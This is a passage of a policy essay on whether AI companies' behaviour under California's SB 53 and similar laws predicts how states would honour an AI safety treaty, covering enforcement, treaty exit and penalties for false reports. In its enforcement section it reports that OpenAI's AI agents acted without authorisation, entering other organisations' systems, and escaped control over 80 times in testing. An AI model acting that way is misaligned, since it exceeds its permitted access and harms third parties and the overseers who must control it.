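Another reply is that regulating companies is not so different from holding states to treaties. Goldsmith and Levinson accept that people obey ordinary law for many reasons besides fear of punishment, and that weak states may fail to enforce their laws against rich corporations. But they still think the state's power to punish is a significant part of why people comply. Evidence about companies is therefore most useful for understanding states when the companies' behaviour does not depend on that power.

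### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population holds for another. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers tend to list threats to generalising from a study and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. A list of differences between companies and states is a list of such threats.

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the answer is:

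`P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)`

The symbols have the following meanings:

- `x` is the treatment and `y` is the outcome.
- `do(x)` means that someone imposes the treatment. This differs from observing people who chose it, who may be unusual in other ways.
- `z` is a characteristic that affects how well the treatment works, here age.
- `P` is a probability in the population studied, Los Angeles, and `P*` is one in the target population, New York. A vertical bar means "given".
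- `Σ_z` means "add up over every value of z".

Suppose the treatment cures 60% of people under 50 and 20% of older people. Half of Los Angeles is under 50, so the treatment would cure 40% of the city. If only a quarter of New York is under 50, the formula combines the trial's cure rate for each age group with New York's age proportions, giving 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%.

For an AI treaty, `x` could be a duty to publish and update a self-written pledge, and `y` could be the party weakening that pledge in a revision. Companies are the population studied and states are the target. The characteristics in `z` would include whatever affects weakening, such as competition or the presence of an enforcer. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to be subject to SB 53, so no one can put reliable numbers into the formula, but it still shows what one would have to know.

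The formula gives wrong answers if `z` is only a marker for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skills, which correlate with age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers learn these skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skills will tend to differ in age, and so in how they respond.

The record on companies can mislead in a similar way. The six companies that did best on their White House commitments all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have improved their conduct, or the members may simply be large developers that can spare staff for safety policy. If membership itself had no effect, founding a similar forum for states would not improve their conduct either.

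The formula also fails if the treatment changes `z`. Watchdogs can scrutinise companies' frameworks partly because companies publish them. A treaty would likewise give outsiders more to read, so if scrutiny makes parties keep their promises, today's scrutiny of governments is the wrong figure to use. One would instead need `P*(z|do(x))`, the scrutiny states would face under the treaty, and would have to know how states respond to it.

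### Where the company data run out

Suppose that only the presence of an enforcer matters. With the duty to publish in place throughout, the formula becomes:

`P*(weaken) = P(weaken|enforcer) P*(enforcer) + P(weaken|no enforcer) P*(no enforcer)`

Few states have an enforcer above them, so `P*(no enforcer)` is close to 1, and the estimate for states depends almost entirely on `P(weaken|no enforcer)`, the probability that a party without an enforcer weakens its commitments. Data on companies under a mandate can't be used to estimate this probability, because all of those companies have an enforcer.

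Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes it as the assumption that individuals in the study represent all members of the target population. In the notation above, `P(z)` must be greater than zero whenever `P*(z)` is. The assumption remains standard in recent work such as *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025).

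Studying the same companies more closely would not solve the problem. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) shows that the group a study's results can extend to depends on who took part, regardless of what the researchers measured. A study of only highly motivated people leaves out the less motivated even if nobody recorded motivation. Ten more years of SB 53 would likewise add data only about companies with an enforcer.

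*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common ways around the problem as less than ideal. Researchers can narrow the target population, which here would mean asking only about states that have accepted an outside body with power to punish them. Or they can drop the characteristic that causes the problem from `z`, but that is safe only if the enforcer makes no difference to the behaviour, which is the point in doubt. The paper proposes instead combining the study's data with a simulation model that draws on outside information. No such model exists for an AI treaty, but states' conduct under other treaties could supply some of the information.

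#### Does the voluntary period fill the gap?

No American law required developers to have a safety framework before 2026, so the earlier record might seem to show how parties behave without an enforcer. The table compares that period with the other situations.

| | Someone can compel the party | Nobody can compel the party |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to publish a pledge | Companies under SB 53 | States under an AI treaty |
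| No legal duty to publish a pledge | Companies before the laws | States today |

No official could then punish a company merely for breaking its framework. But companies could still face lawsuits for deceiving their customers, and investors could still withdraw their money. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies on a law that applies with or without SB 53.

Companies could also expect regulation, since California's legislature was already debating SB 1047 in 2024. Some may have published frameworks in the hope of avoiding a stricter law, but a state has no legislature above it that could pass one. States under a treaty therefore have a legal duty that companies in this period lacked, but they do not have courts in the background as the companies did.

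The voluntary period still provides evidence about narrower causes, such as fines. Several companies published their safety frameworks just before the Paris summit, although nobody could fine them for being late. A fine for lateness is therefore not necessary to make companies publish, which removes one reason to expect states to behave differently. The companies might still have published less if they had not been subject to courts or investors.

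### Two ways to use evidence about companies

So far the question has been whether states would behave like companies, so that evidence about companies could be applied to them by analogy. That evidence can also bear on a treaty even if states behave differently, because a state can keep its pledge by regulating the companies in its territory. The state's compliance then depends partly on what those companies do.

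Suppose a state pledges that every large developer on its territory will publish a safety framework and follow it. For the pledge to work, the state has to pass a law, enforce it, and get the developers to change what they do. Evidence from companies under SB 53 is relevant to how developers would respond, but it does not show whether a government would pass the law or keep enforcing it when a rival state pulls ahead.

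Using the evidence this way still requires generalizing from one population to another, for example from developers in California to developers in Japan. This is a much smaller step than generalizing from companies to states, because both groups of developers are subject to a government that can punish them. Goldsmith and Levinson observe that states can enforce most of their laws against most actors in their territories most of the time. This approach is less useful where the state builds the AI itself, since there may be no separate company to regulate.

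#### Weakened revisions as an analogy

Zhu found that three-quarters of the material changes to companies' existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Whether this finding can be applied to states by analogy depends on what caused those changes.

People at Anthropic said competition was one cause. States also compete over AI, and China and the United States have no common government that could restrain them both. States therefore probably face the same pressure to weaken a pledge, and it may be stronger for them.

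Inexperience may be another cause. Governments would be at least as likely as developers to write early pledges that they later found unworkable.

The effect of having no enforcer is harder to predict. SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks, and the threat of punishment may encourage them to remove specific promises. A government that expects no penalty can leave an ambitious pledge in place and ignore it. States might therefore weaken their written pledges less often than companies do, but also comply with them less.

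The duty may also differ. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* lists among its assumptions that both populations receive the same treatment. A treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement would violate this assumption because it would expect pledges to grow stronger. The evidence supports the prediction that states would feel pressure to weaken their pledges, but the 75% figure is weak evidence of how often they would do so.

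#### Weakened revisions as a component

Suppose the state keeps its pledge in full. Its law stays in force, and every large developer has a framework. The developers can still weaken those frameworks year after year, as they have done under SB 53, and the state can truthfully report each time that they all comply. The pledge would then provide less protection even though it had not changed.

This prediction depends on developers in the pledging state facing pressures similar to those on the developers Zhu studied, not on states resembling companies. The pressures are likely to be similar because the two groups of developers often compete in the same market. The 75% figure is a more reasonable starting point here than in the analogy, though a different law or a less competitive market could change that number.

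The two uses of the evidence also support different rules. The itemised list of changes that Zhu proposes would show if states weakened their own pledges. It would not show changes to companies' frameworks, so states would also have to report how their developers' frameworks had changed since the last report.

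## An enforcer above the company and none above the state

An enforcer is a body with legal authority to compel a party, or to punish it, without that party's consent in the particular case. It can hold any of three powers:

- to bind a party that never agreed to the rule;
- to punish a party that breaks the rule;
- to stop a party from escaping the rule by leaving.

California has all three over AI developers, within limits. No institution has all three over states, although a few have one or two.

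### Binding without consent

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other companies raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed. The law binds them anyway. The same article attributes Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047 to the technology industry's objections. Developers can therefore influence which rules become law, but they cannot opt out of a law once it passes.

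A state can opt out of a treaty by not joining, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The nearest thing to an exception is the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and calls on them to report what they have done. Each government writes its own laws, so the resolution resembles a hybrid design, though most states were not asked to agree to it.

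The Council could in principle do the same for AI. But the United States and China, whose pledges would matter most because they have the leading developers, can each veto a resolution, so neither would be bound unless it agreed.

### How much enforcement companies have faced

California's Attorney General has to go to court to obtain a penalty under SB 53, which would normally leave a public record. There is no sign of a penalty so far. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines and set a precedent for the law. Neither that allegation nor the one in September is known to have led to a case under SB 53.

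The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger company. A developer would need to commit many violations before the fines mattered much financially.

#### The suit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action so far uses older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its AI agents acted without authorisation. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first any state has brought over the cyberattacks.

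International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims that Bonta makes against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the testing's potential harm outweighs its social value.

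The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

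The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and NPR, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the case. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 prohibits.

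There are plausible reasons for preferring the older laws. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would begin with a dispute about what the framework requires, and OpenAI has already called some of the framework's wording ambiguous. Another reason is that SB 53 provides for penalties, whereas the Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a company to stop what it is doing.

The money at stake under the older law is hard to estimate because courts can count violations in different ways. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted the company's deceptive communications one by one.

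If this case is typical, SB 53 is only part of what enforces companies' safety promises. Other states have relied on general laws too. Mint reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and nonprofits have separately sued several developers under the Unfair Competition Law. A treaty that copied only SB 53's duties would not have these laws to help enforce it.

#### What an enforcer can find out

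California has already obtained information that the public did not have. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The incidents are self-reported, and International Business Times UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

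The state did not get everything it wanted, even with legal authority. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's claim to have engaged constructively is hard to reconcile with that account, and a court may have to decide between them.

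An enforcer also needs people who understand the technology. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). That was less than two months before SB 53 took effect.

An enforcer must also be willing to act, and California has reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is only one case, but it suggests that an enforcer can act against a company on which its own finances partly depend.

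### Whether Washington will displace the enforcer

California is itself subject to a higher authority. Congress can pre-empt state law by replacing a state's rules or forbidding the state to enforce them. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a decision the California Attorney General's Office welcomed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. Among other things, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

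An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said at a February conference that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either. By October, California Attorney General Bonta's office had counted three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI, all of which he had opposed (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 appears to remain in force, but the FRONTIER Act, the bill for a single national standard, could change that.

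The effect on companies would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress passed its own version of SB 53, developers would answer to a different enforcer. If it only stopped states from enforcing their laws, developers would be in a position closer to that of states under a treaty. Their conduct would then provide some of the missing evidence about how parties behave without an enforcer, although private lawsuits and other general laws might still constrain them.

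### What can punish a state

#### Other states

States can punish one another. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a treaty can entitle the other parties to suspend it, and customary international law allows a wronged state to take proportionate countermeasures. The threat of these responses supports the reciprocity that Goldsmith and Levinson use to explain compliance.

The World Trade Organization has the most developed system of retaliation. It cannot fine a member, but it can authorise the injured member to raise tariffs or suspend other obligations. In 2009 its arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate against American cotton subsidies. The United States agreed the next year to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers while most of the subsidies continued. Brazil had enough leverage to get compensation but not prompt compliance. Since 2019 the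 organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Retaliation in kind would work badly for AI safety. When one country raises tariffs, another can respond with tariffs that mainly hurt the offender. But a state that answered a broken safety pledge by relaxing its own safeguards would increase the danger to everyone, including itself. Climate treaties have the same problem, since no government can usefully punish another by emitting more carbon dioxide.

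States could retaliate in other ways, such as by restricting access to advanced chips or to their markets. Only states that control something the offender needs can do this, and they may want to use the same leverage for other purposes. Retaliating against the strongest AI powers would also be expensive. A small state that hosts no major developer would have much more reason to fear retaliation than China or the United States would.

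#### National and regional courts

Citizens of some countries can take their own governments to court. In *Urgenda*, a case brought by a Dutch environmental foundation, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled in December 2019 that the government had to cut the country's emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court based this duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

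The judges based the 25% figure on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reduction range for developed countries, which governments had repeatedly endorsed. They also faulted the Dutch government for not explaining why a cut smaller than its previous 30% target would be adequate. The order carried no fine. Dutch emissions ended up about 25% lower in 2020, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter.

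*KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by a group of older Swiss women, shows what happens when a government is less cooperative. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because it had missed an earlier emissions target and had not set a carbon budget or equivalent limit on national emissions. The court left the choice of measures to Switzerland.

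Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country need take no further action on the ruling. The government later argued that it already met the court's requirements. In March 2025, the committee of European governments that supervises such judgments declined to close the case and asked for more information. The committee can keep pressing Switzerland to act but has no power to enact a Swiss climate law.

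Courts of this kind could help enforce an AI pledge, but only in some countries. Federal courts dismissed *Juliana*, a comparable climate case against the US government, ruling that judges could not provide the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. China's courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party. The governments with the most influence over frontier AI are therefore among the least likely to face an order like the one in *Urgenda*.

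Judges would also have trouble finding an AI equivalent of the 25% figure. On climate, governments had agreed on a temperature goal, and scientists had estimated the emissions cuts needed to pursue it. AI risk management has few quantitative benchmarks, so a judge could more easily enforce a specific pledge than decide whether a vague one was adequate.

#### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded, in a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, that the Paris Agreement gives states limited discretion in setting their climate targets. A state must exercise due diligence in preparing its pledge, which must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the treaty's temperature goal.

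The court said that submitting successive pledges is an obligation of result, so a state that submits nothing has broken the treaty. It said that pursuing domestic measures to achieve the pledge is an obligation of conduct, which a state can meet by making a proper effort. The court also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions with due diligence.

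That last point would matter for AI, where private companies do most of the frontier development. The rest of the opinion would be harder to apply to AI. The judges could interpret "highest possible ambition" because the Paris Agreement contains those words, and they could ask whether a pledge was adequate because the parties share a temperature goal. A treaty without such terms would give judges less basis for assessing a pledge.

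The court also found a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, which applies even to states outside the climate treaties. Customary law is a little like California's Unfair Competition Law in that both set general rules that apply whether or not anyone has signed a specific promise. But the court's advisory opinions do not bind states, and it can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Even then, enforcement can fail. After Nicaragua won a case against the United States in 1986, the United States refused to pay compensation and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

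#### Fines from the European Union

The EU comes closest to having an enforcer above states. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. If the state ignores the judgment, the court can impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay, for failing to comply with an earlier ruling on asylum.

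Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began to deduct the money from EU funds owed to it. The Commission had done the same to Poland, which was facing daily fines over a disciplinary body for judges. Poland abolished the body in 2022, but this only partly satisfied the court, which halved the daily fine the following year.

These cases show that a state can be punished. But the EU could collect penalties from Hungary and Poland only because it was already sending them large sums and both had accepted its court's authority when they joined. A treaty body that doesn't pay its members can't collect penalties by deducting them from payments. Few governments outside the EU have accepted a similar arrangement, and China and the United States are unlikely to do so for AI.

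### Leaving

A company can leave a jurisdiction by moving its offices or by no longer selling there. Moving would probably not free a developer from SB 53, because the law defines developers by their computing and revenue rather than by where they are headquartered. OpenAI also committed to remain in California when it restructured in October 2025, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

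A company that withdraws from a large market loses its customers there. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Partial withdrawal is more common. Meta, for example, kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. Companies can leave smaller jurisdictions more easily, so a jurisdiction's power to prevent exit depends on the size of its market as well as its law.

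States can usually leave a treaty by giving notice. The Paris Agreement did not allow a party to give notice in its first three years, and a party that gives notice must still wait a year before leaving. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

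The Paris Agreement imposed no penalty either time the United States withdrew. But its waiting period for withdrawal kept the country formally bound for most of Trump's first term and made it easy for his successor to reverse course. No other party followed the United States out in 2020. An AI treaty might be less resilient, because many countries produce a substantial share of the world's emissions, whereas very few host a leading AI developer. If one of those few left, the others would have a strong competitive reason to follow.

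A state's ability to leave also limits how severe a treaty's penalties can be. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada was far above its target. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and was out before the first period ended a year later. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on emissions credits. A larger penalty gives a company under SB 53 a stronger reason to comply, but it can also give a state a reason to leave the treaty.

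A state that leaves a security treaty may face harsher consequences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006. But the sanctions did not bring it back into the treaty, and the Council could agree on them partly because none of its permanent members was the target.

### Does compliance depend on punishment?

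Missing punishments matter only if punishment is what makes parties comply, and Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that it usually isn't. They held that states generally intend to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate terms that suit them, find it burdensome to reconsider each obligation whenever it becomes inconvenient, and feel some duty to do what they have agreed.

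They attribute most non-compliance to other causes. Governments may disagree in good faith about what ambiguous treaty language requires. A government may lack the money, expertise or administrative control to carry out its promise. The changes a treaty requires can also take years. They recommend managing compliance through reporting, review, technical help and dispute settlement. They consider sanctions too costly and too hard to organise for regular use.

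George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states comply with most treaties but argued that many of them require little more than states would have done anyway. They called the extent of the required change the "depth" of cooperation. Deeper agreements give each party more to gain by cheating, so cheating must be punished more strongly.

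A simplified version of their argument is that a party will keep a costly promise only if:

`c < p × L`

Here `c` is what the party would gain by breaking the promise, `p` is the probability that others detect the breach and respond, and `L` is the loss their response would cause. If breaking a pledge would gain a state the equivalent of $10 billion, and others would detect the breach and respond half the time, their response would have to cause a loss of more than $20 billion to deter it. If breaking the pledge would gain the state almost nothing, mild criticism would be enough.

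Chayes and Chayes would object that many breaches involve no such calculation. The history of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly supports them. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. Foreign donors helped pay to close the Russian factories that made the chemicals, and production ended in 2000. But the other parties had also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, so the case does not show that assistance would have worked alone.

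The companies' record contains evidence for both sides. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved the unclear wording and limited capacity that Chayes and Chayes describe, even though OpenAI is one of the world's best-resourced developers. But wording can be vague on purpose, and more technical help would not have removed the competitive pressure that people at Anthropic described.

How much the lack of an enforcer matters for AI pledges probably depends on what states promise. Submitting a report every two years takes little effort, and a government that misses the deadline may well need help more than punishment. A pledge to halt a training run while a rival continues would be deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, and the lack of an enforcer would then be a serious problem.

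### Which findings about companies need an enforcer

The finding that publication duties produce documents depends only slightly on having an enforcer. Companies published frameworks for the Paris summit without the threat of a fine, and SB 53's fines are too small to explain why a large developer would publish. An enforcer would matter more for stragglers, such as the Seoul signatories without a framework. Under a treaty, nobody could force a state that lagged in the same way to produce the required document.

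The hybrid design itself lets parties choose how much to promise, with or without an enforcer, but an enforcer may change how they use that freedom. A developer writing its mandated framework has reason to be cautious, and so does the Dutch government, because judges in *Urgenda* used its abandoned target against it. Under an AI treaty, a modest pledge from a country with strong courts might therefore be worth more than an impressive one from a country without them.

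Companies have weakened their commitments despite having an enforcer, and their disclosure of the changes has not visibly improved. There is little reason to think that states would do better without an enforcer. If a treaty required each pledge to go further than the last, the International Court of Justice's reading of the Paris Agreement would give critics a legal argument against a weaker pledge, but no power to block it.

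Outsiders can compare promises with conduct, but they need an enforcer to get some of the facts. Anyone could check xAI's model against the company's published limit on lying, but only a body with legal powers could press OpenAI for its full list of incidents. Under a treaty, outsiders could still criticise whatever governments publish, but they would learn much less about what happens inside a government's laboratories unless that government had agreed in advance to answer questions.

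It is too early to tell whether a legal duty makes companies keep their safety promises. If companies keep them better under SB 53, the threat of enforcement would be one of the most likely explanations. A result with that explanation would be the hardest to apply to states, because they have no enforcer above them.

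## Penalties for false statements

Governments can respond to a broken pledge only if they learn of it, so a treaty without an enforcer would depend heavily on honest reports. SB 53 lets California fine large AI developers for false statements. Countries rarely face a similar penalty, but this difference matters less if companies are honest for other reasons.

### Broken promises, false reports and vague promises

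Suppose a developer's framework says that outside specialists will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer releases a model without this test, it has broken a promise but has not yet made a false statement about the model. It makes one if it later writes that specialists tested the model.

Another developer's framework might say only that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. That developer can release a model without outside testing and truthfully say that it followed its framework, so nobody can show that it broke its promise or lied about it.

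A rule against false statements covers false reports, but it covers broken promises only if the developer never meant to keep them, which is hard to prove. SB 53 separately penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, but it has no penalty for writing a vague framework.

SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to hide a broken promise. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary that includes how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to fulfil its framework. A developer that skipped a promised test must therefore admit it, omit something the law requires or make a false statement. Even a developer whose framework makes only vague promises must report whether outsiders took part. A treaty could likewise require every state to answer the same factual questions, whatever its pledge says.

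### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the law requires, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate them. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes, however, that only large developers can be fined.

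Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If careful tests supported a developer's claim that its model cannot help build a weapon when the claim was made, the exception should protect the developer even if the claim turns out to be wrong. A developer that sincerely believed the same claim without testing the model would have a much weaker defence, because the statement must also be reasonable.

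The exception also gives some protection to developers that write unclear frameworks. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had complied with a rule but conceded that the rule's wording was ambiguous. Even if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could argue that its own was reasonable and that its claim of compliance was therefore lawful.

The exception was added late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing 18 days before the governor signed the bill, lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

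Such an exception gives companies that speak honestly less reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to say nothing about it at all. The required summaries also prevent complete silence, though a company can still decline interviews. A government facing penalties for false reports would have the same incentive to say less.

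New York's original law prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The March 2026 amendments replaced this with California's two bans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new wording also covers statements made outside those documents and no longer requires the developer to know that a statement is false, but it drops the express reference to omissions.

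The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies both California's bans and its exception. The three laws compare as follows.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | Not mentioned by Davis Wright Tremaine | Yes |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
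| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York also cut its penalties by 90 percent. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced penalties "modest".

New York and Illinois have a separate penalty for false information in the statements that large developers file about their ownership and contact details. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to correct the information.

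### When a false report pays

The earlier reasoning about costly promises also applies to false reports. If a company cares only about money and has only a fine to lose, a false report pays when:

`g > p × F`

Here `g` is what the company gains from the false report, `p` is the probability that the company is caught and fined, and `F` is the fine. To fine the company, the state has to discover the falsehood, sue and win, so `p` may be much lower than the probability that somebody notices the falsehood.

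Suppose a promised safety test would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $50 million in profit. The developer skips the test but reports that it took place. If the chance of a fine is 20%, the fine would have to be at least $250 million to remove the incentive to lie. The next table applies the same hypothetical numbers to the actual maximum fines. The last two rows assume that a court counts 20 separate violations and that New York and Illinois treat all but the first as subsequent violations.

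| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Earlier draft of SB 53, one violation | $10 million | $2 million |
| SB 53, 20 violations | $20 million | $4 million |
| New York or Illinois, 20 violations | $58 million | $11.6 million |

All of these are far below $50 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught, a single $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $1 million. Restoring the $10 million ceiling would not change the result in this example, though it could deter some less profitable lies.

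If large companies report honestly, then, the fine can be only a small part of the reason. Nobody has yet proved a false statement under SB 53, but that is weak evidence of honesty because outsiders can check so little. The other reasons can be added to the condition as `R`, the further losses a company would suffer if others discovered the lie:

`g > p × (F + R)`

For simplicity, this treats discovery and the fine as happening together. In the example, `R` would have to be at least $249 million to deter the lie. That is plausible for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, which could lose customers and staff. It might also face securities claims or a consumer protection suit like California's against OpenAI.

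For most states, the fine `F` is zero. This makes almost no difference, because a state with the same gain and the same probability of exposure would need to fear other losses of $250 million instead of $249 million to be deterred from lying. Whether states would report honestly depends much more on those other losses, `R`, and the probability of exposure, `p`. Governments that cooperate closely with their treaty partners have a lot to lose from a lie, but a powerful state may expect its partners to keep dealing with it anyway. A state can also make exposure unlikely by keeping its programme secret.

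The ban on false statements may still matter more than its fines suggest, because it also affects `p`. It gives California's Attorney General grounds to investigate, and it makes a false safety claim a violation of the law, so California's employment law protects employees who report it.

### Governments that were fined for false statistics

States sometimes pay fines for false reports. In July 2015 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, fined Spain €18.93 million. The Valencia region had failed to record some of its health spending properly, so the deficit figures Spain sent to the EU in March 2012 were too low. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million because its national figures had left out debt belonging to the state of Salzburg.

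The Council imposed both fines under Article 8 of Regulation 1173/2011, which allows it to fine a euro-area country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, whether intentionally or through serious negligence. Both fines were for serious negligence by regional authorities, and neither case involved a finding that the national government had lied.

The maximum fine is 0.2% of the country's GDP, which would have been around €2 billion for Spain. The calculation starts at 5% of the misreported amount and then adjusts for factors such as how serious the conduct was and whether the country cooperated. Spain had misreported €1.893 billion, which gave a starting figure of about €95 million. It paid a fifth of that, or 1% of the misreported amount. Austria had misreported €1.192 billion and paid 45% of its starting figure of about €60 million, or 2.25% of the misreported amount. Like SB 53's penalties,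 these fines would do little by themselves to deter a government with much to gain.

Several unusual conditions made the fines possible:

- Both countries had accepted the EU's authority before the cases arose, and a country accused of misreporting cannot vote on its own fine.
- Common accounting rules define deficits and debt, so officials could measure each error in euros.
- The European Commission had the power to inspect the relevant accounts.
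- Spain could challenge its fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in 2017.

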